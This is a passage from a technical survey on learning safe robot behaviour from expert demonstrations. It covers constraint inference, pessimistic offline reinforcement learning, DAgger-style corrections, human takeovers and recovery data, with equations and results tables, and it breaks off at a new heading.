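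The survey also explains why it matters whether an algorithm learns a constraint or a penalty. Suppose a short path is worth 10 and a long one 9, and the expert takes the long one. Either a penalty of 1.5 on the short path or a ban on it would explain this choice. In a new task where the long path is worth only 8, a policy with the penalty takes the short path, which is still worth 8.5, while a policy with the ban still takes the long one. The ban is the better lesson if the short path crosses a minefield, and the penalty is better if it has a toll booth, but the demonstrations are the same in both cases.

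### Several tasks with one constraint

An expert may avoid a state in one task only because it is out of the way, and demonstrations of another task may pass through it. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use constraints shared across tasks to reduce the number of false constraints inferred from such avoidance. For example, a household robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up.

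Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. The algorithm chooses a new constraint that penalizes what these policies do as much as possible relative to what the experts did, averaged over all the tasks.

With one task, the second step tends to forbid too much. The policies usually keep some randomness, so they occasionally visit every reachable state. The algorithm can then increase the difference by forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

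Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot can walk through the walls but is penalized for doing so, and each of the 10 tasks has a different goal square in the rightmost column. From demonstrations of one task, the algorithm marked 15 of the 64 open squares as walls, including 7 of the 10 goals. Learning a constraint from each task separately and averaging the results still blocked 6 goals, and taking the strictest result for each square blocked all 10. When the algorithm learned one constraint from all 10 tasks together, its final map had every wall in the right place.

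One task can be enough if the engineer already knows what kind of constraint to look for. In two other tests, Kim and colleagues specified the type of constraint, a speed limit in one and a straight boundary in the other, and the algorithm recovered the correct limit and slope.

Guaranteeing that the true constraint is the only possible answer takes far more data. Their sufficient condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and the constraint must have reduced each expert's reward. A grid of 100 squares with four moves would need 400 policies. They also prove a more practical guarantee. With a large enough random sample of tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint will, on average, be about as safe as the experts on new tasks of the same kind.

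The algorithm first searches for tempting behavior that the expert avoided. It starts with no constraint, so the early policies walk straight through walls. This is harmless in simulation, but a real robot would have to commit these violations to learn to avoid them.

### States from which failure is inevitable

A car speeding toward a tree five meters away has not hit it yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Control engineers call the set of such states, together with the failures themselves, the backward reachable tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that inverse constraint learning recovers this larger set rather than the failures alone.

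The proof begins with two experts, one who refuses to hit a tree and one who refuses to enter any state from which hitting it is inevitable. An expert hits the tree if and only if they enter one of those states, so the best policies for both are identical, and no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule the expert follows.

Next, imagine a learner that has no constraint yet and acts with enough randomness to visit every state. A classifier learns to tell its states from the expert's. With unlimited data, the best classifier gives state $s$ the score

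$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite where the expert never goes. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The researchers computed the true tube for each car and compared it with the constraint that Kim and colleagues' algorithm learned from about 200 demonstrations. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the one for the less agile car was larger. For a very agile machine, the tube is hardly bigger than the obstacle. The researchers think this is why earlier experiments, which often used agile machines,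 gave the impression that the algorithms recover the obstacle itself.

The tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, depends on the machine, so a constraint learned on one machine may not suit another. From 20 meters per second, a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared stops in 25 meters, and a truck that brakes half as hard needs 50. A constraint learned from truck drivers would forbid driving at that speed 40 meters from an obstacle. A car under that constraint would have to slow down earlier than necessary, and in a narrow street it might have no permitted route.

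Conversely, a constraint learned from car drivers permits that speed at 30 meters, where the truck can no longer stop. This is safe if the truck's policy plans with the truck's own brakes and satisfies the constraint for the whole trip, since it must then slow down earlier. Using the constraint as an alarm that checks only the current state would be unsafe, but Qadri and colleagues do not analyze that use. They suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. The result should be closer to the obstacle itself, but they have not tested this.

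The assumption that the expert visits every state outside the tube (the set of states from which failure is unavoidable) is less plausible when the expert is careful. A driver who always begins to brake 80 meters away never shows that 60 meters would have been enough. The learned constraint then includes the driver's safety margin as well as the tube, and the data don't show where one ends and the other begins. Demonstrations of many tasks help only if some of them enter that margin.

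### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not try to recover the constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, practices in a simulator and receives the task's reward only in states that resemble the demonstrations. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations. In effect, each step earns

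$$\phi(s)\, r(s,a) + (1-\phi(s)) \log \phi(s)$$

where $r$ is the task reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the state becomes less familiar. SafeQIL also discourages the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state from exceeding the value of a matched state in the demonstrations. This limits the appeal of promising but unexplored shortcuts, while the policy can still learn to return to familiar states.

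The experiments used 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, in which a small robot or car must reach goals, drive in circles, press buttons or push a box. The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that is trained only on the reward; VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints; and SAC-GAIL, which rewards resemblance to the demonstrations. Each entry gives the average safety cost per episode, followed by the average reward.

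| Task | Human | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 44.8 / 7.2 |
| Circle | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 34.0 / 11.9 |
| Button | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 98.2 / 0.1 |
| Push | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 88.0 / 0.8 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% lower than SAC's on the goal task and 77% to 93% lower on the others. It was the most consistent of the learning methods. VICRL had a lower cost on three of the four tasks, but a much lower reward on two of them. ICRL was less safe than SafeQIL on every task. No method came close to the human demonstrators, who had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL on every task except the circle. SafeQIL's negative rewards on the button and push tasks mean it mostly failed at them.

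When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations on two of the tasks, to as many as eight times the original, most methods became less safe or less reliable. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Pessimism about everything unfamiliar

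SafeQIL's penalty measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. Many offline reinforcement learning algorithms contain a similar penalty. These algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose results are not in the data. The penalty's original purpose was to stop the algorithm from relying on overestimates that it has no data to correct.

Li, Misra and colleagues found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that pessimism can produce good and safe behavior even when the rewards in the log are wrong. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives, and trained about 16,000 policies. For a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling, some policies trained on wrong rewards did better than behavior cloning and stayed upright for longer.

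For example, suppose the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1, a trip lasts 100 steps, and the algorithm values leaving the data at −1,000. A policy that stays within the data gets a total reward of at least −100, so the algorithm chooses to stay there whatever the rewards are. The rewards affect only which of the recorded paths it prefers. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem in which the policy must never leave the data.

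This requires looking further ahead than behavior cloning does. In one example, an agent has to reach a key in a grid with lava, and every recorded trip that touched the lava ended there. Behavior cloning copied the steps toward the lava along with the others, and failed. The pessimistic algorithm treated the shortened trips as the worst possible outcome and reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward.

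The guarantee of safety has three conditions:

- The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the log large enough.
- The data must cover only safe states. An engineer can arrange this by deleting the unsafe ones.
- At least one safe policy must be able to stay within the data for the whole task.

Good performance with wrong rewards also requires data with what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data does nearly as well as the best one. Logs of the hopping robot often have this bias because a recording ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the good ones. A simulated running robot's recordings were all 1,000 steps long, and on most of its data sets the policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than cloning. Logs that mixed many kinds of behavior also gave poor results, because a policy could stay within the data and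 still behave badly in many ways. Adding variety to a log can therefore make a pessimistic algorithm more dependent on correct rewards.

Data from a perfect expert satisfy the condition automatically, because an imitator can stay within the data only by doing what the expert did. So a careful expert's log is well suited to this kind of safety.

A pessimistic algorithm cannot distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one. After the forklift driver's first trip, a pessimistic policy would avoid all five squares in the south aisle and the middle passage, including the squares that turned out to be safe. This is the trivial solution that Scobee and Sastry tried to avoid. Inverse constraint learning can do better because it uses the reward to identify which absences need explaining, but it needs a correct reward, which a pessimistic algorithm does not. Labeled examples of bad trajectories,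 if available, would also help to separate dangerous actions from untried ones.

Treating all actions missing from the log alike can also preserve the habits of the people who produced it. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic algorithm may reproduce social biases in its data, and that changing the rewards will not easily correct those biases.

Pessimism also helps little once something has pushed the machine into a situation the data doesn't cover. If a gust of wind moves a car to within half a meter of a drop, the algorithm has no basis for preferring to steer away from it.

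## Collecting corrections from the expert while the learner acts

The drivers on the mountain road have never been half a meter from the drop, but they could easily tell an engineer which way to steer there. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects answers of this kind, in 2011. Many later methods in which people correct a learner as it acts are variations on it.

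1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task. For every state it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
3. The engineer adds these states and answers to all the earlier data.
4. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

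If the first policy drifts toward the drop, the second round of data contains images from near the edge, each labeled "steer left".

The first few policies make mistakes that later ones won't, so the expert can waste time on irrelevant states. DAgger therefore has an optional mixing schedule, in which the expert chooses each action in round $i$ with probability $\beta_i$ and the policy chooses it otherwise. The expert usually has full control in the first round ($\beta_1 = 1$). After that, $\beta_i$ can drop to zero immediately or shrink gradually as $p^{\,i-1}$. With $p = 0.5$, the expert makes one choice in 16 in the fifth round, while with $p = 0.9$ the expert still makes about one in seven in the twentieth.

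### Why the errors stop compounding

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the algorithm commits to a policy $\pi_i$, and only then learns its loss function $\ell_i(\pi)$, which measures how much a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in the states that $\pi_i$ visited. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

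$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi) \;\le\; \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum.

Each $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is a policy's error in the states it reaches itself, which is the $\tilde\varepsilon$ in the recoverability bound. At least one of the $N$ policies must do as well as their average. Its error is therefore at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. With unlimited trips per round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, this gives

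$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

The extra cost now grows with $T$ instead of the $T^2$ in the bound for cloning, unless a cliff makes $u$, the cost of a single wrong action, as large as $T$.

The bound also depends on $\varepsilon_N$ being small, so some policy available to the learner must be able to match the expert in all the states that any of the learners reached. On the foggy road, where only the experts had a radio, no such policy exists, and further rounds of labeling would not create one. (Foster and colleagues' finding that queries do not help in general concerns the opposite case, in which the expert's own policy is available to the learner.)

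The convexity assumption matters too. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that when the loss counts wrong actions, an algorithm that always picks its policy from a fixed set can have regret that never shrinks with more rounds. The paper's solution lets the algorithm combine several policies from the set. Most practitioners avoid the problem by training on a smoother loss, but the policy that minimizes that loss does not always make the fewest mistakes.

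### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. One was Super Tux Kart, played on a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an older method that switches at random between the policies from different rounds, the kart fell about twice per lap even after 20 rounds.

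The second game was Super Mario Bros., and the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Over 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the expert gave up control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Cloning did much worse. The expert had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of Mario standing right next to one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck there too at first, but the expert then labeled those states.

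These are good results, but mistakes in a game are free. A fallen kart reappears in the middle of the track.

### Labeling without the controls

The kart's expert was a person, and people find this kind of labeling hard. A driver usually turns the wheel a little, sees what the car does and adjusts. Someone choosing a steering angle for a recorded image gets no such feedback. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) point out in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* that the labeler cannot tell whether the size of the correction is right. They cite earlier work in which policies trained on such labels tended to be unstable.

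Standard DAgger also requires the learner to act without interruption while it is still bad at the task. On the mountain road, the first policy might drive over the edge, and a correct label for the last image before the fall would come too late to prevent it.

Takeovers address both problems. A supervisor watches the learner and takes control when something looks wrong, and the supervisor's actions become new training data. The supervisor feels the effect of each correction immediately and usually stops the learner's mistakes before they finish. The drawback is that only the states during a takeover get labels, whereas DAgger's expert labels every state the learner reaches.

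### What triggers the handover

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger, 2019), the supervisor decides when to take over and when to hand back control, which requires constant attention. Ablett and colleagues note that people react with a delay and that nobody knows in advance how many corrections a policy will need.

Other methods try to have the learner signal when it needs help. HG-DAgger includes part of such a method. It trains several networks, uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty, and classes a state as unsafe if its uncertainty exceeds the average just before human takeovers. Its inventors suggested alerting the supervisor when this threshold is crossed but, according to Ablett and colleagues, did not build this. SafeDAgger trains a separate network to predict whether the policy's next action will differ from the expert's. This requires an expert who can answer on demand.

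Ablett and colleagues' system, FIRE, trains a classifier to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's. If several steps in a row look unlike the expert's, the robot stops and asks the supervisor whether it was about to fail. If so, the supervisor moves the robot to a state from which its policy should be able to finish the task. This works only for slow tasks, such as a robot arm's, because a car at highway speed can't stop and wait for an answer.

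| Method | What triggers the handover | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger with mixing | Chance, with probability $\beta_i$ at each step | An expert available at every step |
| HG-DAgger | The supervisor's judgment | Constant attention |
| SafeDAgger | A predicted difference from the expert's action | An expert who answers on demand |
| FIRE | Several steps in a row that look unlike the expert's | A task slow enough to pause |
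| Aero-VPA | Six fixed rules, such as an obstacle too close ahead | A complete map of the obstacles |

Uncertainty is a weak trigger for intervention when a policy is confidently wrong. The drone in Aero-VPA, Lee's study of flight through simulated forests, had a fallback that made it brake when five prediction networks disagreed. Lee traced 27 crashes of one policy and found that the fallback was inactive in the last second before each crash. All five networks used the same image encoder. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, the networks agree and are all wrong.

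### What an early takeover leaves out

Suppose a safety driver on the mountain road takes the wheel whenever the car comes within a meter of the drop. The new data improve on the old by covering the range from two meters to one, but they still contain nothing from half a meter away. A more nervous safety driver would take the wheel sooner, so the data would cover even less.

An early takeover also hides what the policy would have done next. Without the driver's 50 takeovers, the car might have ended in the ravine all 50 times or steered back by itself 48 times, and the log would be the same either way. The log also doesn't show why the driver took over. The car could have been too close to the edge, or there could have been a cyclist around the bend. Takeovers therefore add states to a careful expert's record, but they show few consequences of the policy's actions and none of the expert's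 reasons for stepping in.

Some methods discard part of the little evidence available about failures. In the RaC study, described in the next part of this section, the robot's own actions enter the training data only if it completed the whole task without help. If a person intervened, only the person's actions remain. This keeps a cloned policy from copying the steps that led to trouble, but it also removes the best available evidence of what the supervisor was reacting to. Because the intervention had already prevented the failure, the training data contain neither the failure nor the robot's steps toward it.

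In a simulator, the timing of the handover can be made independent of the supervisor's caution. Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *InfraVLA*, trained a warehouse robot that can also see through the building's ceiling cameras. They let its policy run until the robot was half a meter off the demonstrated path, then chose a random takeover point between the last step on the path and that moment. A planning program steered the robot back from the chosen point. The recoveries therefore start from deviations of all sizes up to about half a meter.

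A method can learn something from when the supervisor takes over. HG-DAgger uses this timing to set its threshold, and FIRE uses it to adjust its alarm. FIRE becomes quicker to raise an alarm if the supervisor stops the robot before one sounds, and slower if the supervisor dismisses one. This feedback changes only how many steps in a row may look unlike the expert's. It also relies on guesses, because an alarm counts as correct if the supervisor agrees that the robot would have failed, and nobody lets the robot continue to find out.

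The absence of a takeover is harder to interpret, because the supervisor may have approved of what the robot was doing or may not have been watching.

### Going back before going on

Once supervisors take control, they usually finish the step that the robot was failing at. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead asked them to move the robot back to a state that is common in the original demonstrations before completing the step, although this is less efficient. For example, if the robot fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, the supervisor returns the spatula to where scooping normally starts and tries again from there. A heat map on the supervisor's screen shows where the grippers usually were in the original demonstrations. The episode ends after the takeover, because later steps would otherwise start from states that the robot did not reach by itself.

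Ordinary demonstrations contain little recovery behavior. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found at least one recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes. Takeovers without the new rule also contained little recovery. In a simulated assembly task, they had about one frame of recovery for every three of correction, and about one for every ten in later rounds. With the rule, the ratio of recovery to correction stayed between 1:1 and 1:2.

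Going back to the start of a step is arguably easier to learn than fixing the problem on the spot, because many positions are acceptable for starting a step but few count as finishing it. A robot that can get back to the start can also try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent and failures do no lasting harm.

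Hu and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot that had to put a shirt on a hanger and hang it on a rack. With 5 hours of data in total, the robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. Two earlier systems reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of demonstrations and roughly 63.6% with 116 hours. Those systems used different robots and setups, so the tenfold or larger reduction in data is only a rough indication. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, where the comparison is fairer, the method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations, and it consistently beat HG-DAgger-style takeovers.

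They also report that policies which recovered more often in their successful runs had higher success rates, and compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparisons above, because the policies with more recoveries came from later rounds and so had also trained on more data.

The method mainly adds examples to a careful expert's record that start in trouble and end in a familiar situation. But it relies on being able to try again, which is possible after ruining a burger but not after driving a car into a ravine.

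### Corrections together with outcomes

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model learns from takeovers, but also from demonstrations and from its own unassisted attempts, which people label as successes or failures.

Amin and colleagues give several reasons why corrections are not enough in practice, contrary to theory. Taking over disrupts the task, and even expert operators don't do it consistently well. Takeovers can fix large mistakes, but they do little to improve finer qualities such as speed. Similarly, retraining the base policy on takeovers helped only a little in Guo and colleagues' power-strip experiment.

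The labels make it possible to learn from the unassisted attempts without copying their mistakes. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, as a negative number, and gives a very low value when it expects failure. The advantage of an action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$ is then

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

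where each step has a reward $r$ of −1. Suppose the network expects 100 more steps, and 10 steps later it expects 85. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, so the robot has gained five steps. If it drops the cup instead, $V$ falls sharply and the advantage is strongly negative.

The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra text input that labels each action. The label is "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy therefore learns bad actions under the negative label, and in operation it always receives the positive one.

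Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task, the method more than doubled tasks completed per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Output per hour also doubled for assembling cardboard boxes, where each of two rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

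The T-shirt result suggests that outcomes, which a careful expert's log lacks, can sometimes replace corrections entirely. Collecting them took 1,200 attempts, many of which presumably failed. Failure is acceptable here because a badly folded T-shirt does no harm.

Amin and colleagues found it useful to label every human correction as positive, regardless of what the value function predicts. They say this is reasonable if human experts always provide good corrections. But it also means that an unnecessary takeover by a nervous supervisor counts as an improvement over what the robot was doing.

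### A drone that stopped improving

Lee's drone is a harder test, because a drone can't pause in midair and a collision ends the flight. The cloned policy had failed all 60 of its test missions by repeating its own last command. Lee then ran three rounds of DAgger with a planning program as the supervisor. The program knew the position of every tree, labeled every state that the drone reached, and took over under any of six conditions:

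- an obstacle is too close ahead for the current speed;
- the altitude is below 0.8 meters;
- the drone is more than 1.5 meters off the planned path;
- its heading is more than 75° off the path;
- it has missed a waypoint;
- it has made no progress for 5 seconds.

Each round had 201 missions. The supervised missions in the table took place in the training forests, and the solo missions took place in new ones. The last two columns show the difference, in meters per second, between the policy's command and the supervisor's on states that the drone reached in rounds 2 and 3 and that the policy had not trained on.

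| Policy | Success with supervisor | Success alone | Error, round 2 states | Error, round 3 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 73.6% | 0% | 0.50 | – |
| After one round | 82.6% | 21.1% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| After two rounds | 94.0% | 12.8% | – | 0.47 |

The supervised results measure the drone and its supervisor together, so their steady improvement doesn't show that the policy itself improved. The policy flew for about half the time in the first round and 64% of the time in the third. When it flew alone, the policy did significantly worse after two rounds than after one. For the third round, Lee tried four training methods meant to reduce the copying, such as hiding the last command or giving more weight to frames in which the command changes. These policies succeeded on 11.1% to 15.6% of the missions, and none beat the first-round policy.

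The first round also hardly changed the error on states that the drone reached by itself, which was 0.50 meters per second before and 0.49 after. The cloned policy's error on the expert's own flights was 0.02. On the expert's flights, the corrected policies still copied the last command. In Lee's swap test, a different last command changed the first-round policy's output by 0.96 meters per second, while a different image changed it by only 0.02. The corrections did teach the policy something, because the image had more influence on states from the policy's own flights.

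Lee concludes that it is still an open question how a policy can use information about its own motion without copying it. A shield with no learned parts did help. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and changes commands that would bring the drone too close to one. With the shield, the first-round policy's success rate rose from 21.1% to 52.2% and its crash rate fell from 72.2% to 22.2%, although more missions ran out of time. The success rates of all six corrected policies rose by 30 to 34.4 percentage points. Lee trained each policy only once, and revised the shield after flying some of the test missions. On the missions not used for the revision, the success rate was almost the same, at 52.1%.

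Part of the plateau may come from information hidden from the policy, though Lee did not test this. The drone's camera covers 73° in front of it. The expert's command pointed outside this view, or to a spot without a valid depth reading, in 3.7% of frames on the expert's own flights and in 34% of frames in the states that the first-round policy reached. The supervisor, which had a map, could still give the right answer in those frames, but the policy often could not see what made it right. If this contributed to the plateau, $\varepsilon_N$ in the proof would stay high however many rounds Lee ran.

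Vierling and colleagues had much more success against a similar shortcut. Their warehouse robot had to use ceiling cameras to choose an aisle that no forklift was blocking. But in the demonstrations, every crossing to the other aisle began with the same slight turn, so the policy relied on the robot's current heading instead of the forklift's position. It reached the goal in 77.8% of 72 simulated test runs and took the shortest route in 44.4%. Further training that included six recoveries from the policy's own mistakes raised these figures to 100% and 91.7%. The same amount of further training without recoveries left the success rate at 75.0%.

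This robot's problem was easier than the drone's in at least two ways. The ceiling cameras showed everything it needed to choose the right aisle, and its small deviations were enough to break the link between heading and route. The drone's last command usually still predicts the next one, even when a flight is going badly. The recoveries also had to come from the policy's own mistakes. When Vierling and colleagues tried staged starting positions on a real robot instead, performance got worse.

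## Adding failures, near misses and recoveries to the training data

Takeovers require a running policy and a supervisor to watch it, but engineers can also add to the expert's demonstrations before any policy runs. They can disturb the expert during recording, record recoveries from deliberately staged failures, or collect examples of bad behavior and label them as bad.

### Noise in the expert's controls

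Suppose a driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees, but a computer adds noise and the car steers by 3. The driver sees the car drift and corrects it. The log stores the angles the driver chose, so a policy trained on the log learns the correction but not the noise.

Laskey and colleagues developed this idea into an algorithm, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), in 2017. The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make, but nobody knows those before training. DART therefore alternates between collecting data and adjusting the noise:

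1. The expert gives some demonstrations under the current noise.
2. A policy trains on all the demonstrations so far.
3. The algorithm compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded states, and computes the covariance of the differences:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1T\, E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\pi_{\hat\theta}(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\pi_{\hat\theta}(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top}$$

4. It rescales this matrix to get the noise for the next round:

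$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

Here $\alpha$ is the engineer's guess of the final policy's total squared error over a trajectory. The rescaled noise always has a total variance of $\alpha/T$ per step, so the measured errors determine only how the noise is spread across the controls. If steering is the only control, the noise level depends on the guess and not on the measured errors.

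DART's noise only roughly imitates a policy's errors. If a policy always steers one degree too far to the right, DART still adds noise to the left as often as to the right, with a new draw at every step. The noise partly cancels out over many steps, while the policy's errors are always in the same direction.

In a simulated humanoid walking task, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to push clutter aside and reach an object, policies trained with DART did 62% better on average than those trained on undisturbed demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues assume that noise doesn't change how the expert acts, and they acknowledge that this may not hold for people.

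### When plain noise is enough

The tuning may be unnecessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that noise of a fixed size, equally strong in every control, can prevent errors from compounding exponentially. This holds even for systems that are unstable without steering. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that, on such systems, every method can fail if it has only undisturbed demonstrations. The engineer does not need to retrain in rounds or ask the expert what to do in states the learner reaches.

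Systems A and B show why this works. Their experts left identical logs because $p$ was always zero, but if a disturbance adds 0.1 to the control $u$, then $p$ is 0.1 at the next step. Expert A then adds −0.14 to its usual control and expert B adds 0.09, so one disturbed step is enough to tell them apart. A learner's errors also enter through the controls, so noise added there pushes the system in the directions those errors can. The noise doesn't have to reach every possible state.

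The main condition is that the expert can recover. Suppose two copies of the system run under the expert's policy, with disturbances $u_k$ added to the controls of one and $u_k'$ to those of the other. The distance between them must satisfy

$$\lVert x_t - x_t'\rVert \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1-x_1'\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k-u_k'\rVert$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a single push loses about two thirds of its effect in ten steps. Repeated pushes of size at most $\sigma$ can move the system no further than $C\sigma/(1-\rho)$, or $10\sigma$, from its undisturbed path. A driver on the mountain road who receives pushes of up to 10 centimeters per step would therefore stay within a meter of the usual path, and at least a meter from the drop.

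No driver can recover after going over the edge, so the condition can hold only on the road. The engineer also has to reduce the noise where the margin is narrow, so the data cover the fewest deviations in the places where deviating is most dangerous.

On a simulated running robot, plain noise improved cloning about as much as DART and DAgger, if the noise was large enough. On the humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either. Poor early policies hurt DAgger's performance, and DART sometimes shaped the noise too aggressively. Plain noise thus seems a reasonable first choice when the expert has room to recover.

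### Recording recoveries from staged failures

Small disturbances produce only small corrections. Demonstrating how to continue after a failed attempt requires someone to create the failure first, which is slow with a robot. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people wearing head-mounted cameras set up failed states and correct them by hand, one after another. The demonstrators produced about 517 usable recoveries per hour, compared with 49 for operators controlling a robot.

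The tests used four tabletop tasks on real robots: inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping trash into a dustpan and emptying it, seating a disk in a groove, and stacking two cubes. Each policy had 20 trials per task (80 in total) from a normal start and the same number from a failed state, such as a brush still outside its tube after an attempt. Every policy in the table was trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, plus the data listed.

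| Additional data per task | Success from normal starts | Success from failed states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, with the EgoRecovery design | 80.0% | 85.0% |

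The clearest result is that adding robot recoveries to the data raised the model's recoveries from 0 out of 80 to 42 out of 80. The added demonstrations also doubled the number of robot demonstrations, which may explain part of the gain, but 300 extra human successes produced no recoveries. Once the data included robot recoveries, human successes helped almost as much as human recoveries did under ordinary training (65.0% against 71.2%).

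Human recoveries alone did little because a hand and a gripper move differently. The EgoRecovery design therefore transfers only four numbers, $c$, which summarize how large the remaining correction is and how it unfolds over the next 8% of the episode. The robot learns the direction of movement and how to handle contact from its own data. Another output, the gate $g$, estimates the probability that the robot needs to recover. If $H$ stands for the robot network's internal features just before it chooses an action, the design changes them to

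$$\tilde H = H + g\,\big(H \odot \Gamma(c) + B(c)\big)$$

where $\Gamma$ and $B$ are learned functions. When $g$ is near zero, the features stay as they were. Keeping the gate open all the time reduced success from normal starts from 80.0% to 70.0%, and setting $c$ to zero during the test reduced success from failed states from 85.0% to 65.0%.

The evidence for this design is weaker than the evidence for adding robot recoveries. Ge and colleagues trained each policy once, and the 95% confidence intervals for 71.2% and 85.0% overlap. Human recordings also can't replace the robot's own. For the same collection effort, 80 robot recoveries gave 60.0% and a mixture of 50 robot and 300 human recoveries gave 85.0%, but a mixture of 20 robot and 600 human recoveries gave less than 85.0%.

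The staged failures in the tests came from the same families as those in training. Staged starts had made Vierling and colleagues' warehouse robot worse, but here performance improved when the policy began from normal starts. This suggests that staging can also help with a policy's own mistakes, at least on these tasks. But people can stage only the failures they think of, and they will find few ideas in a careful expert's record.

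### Turning bad examples into a cost

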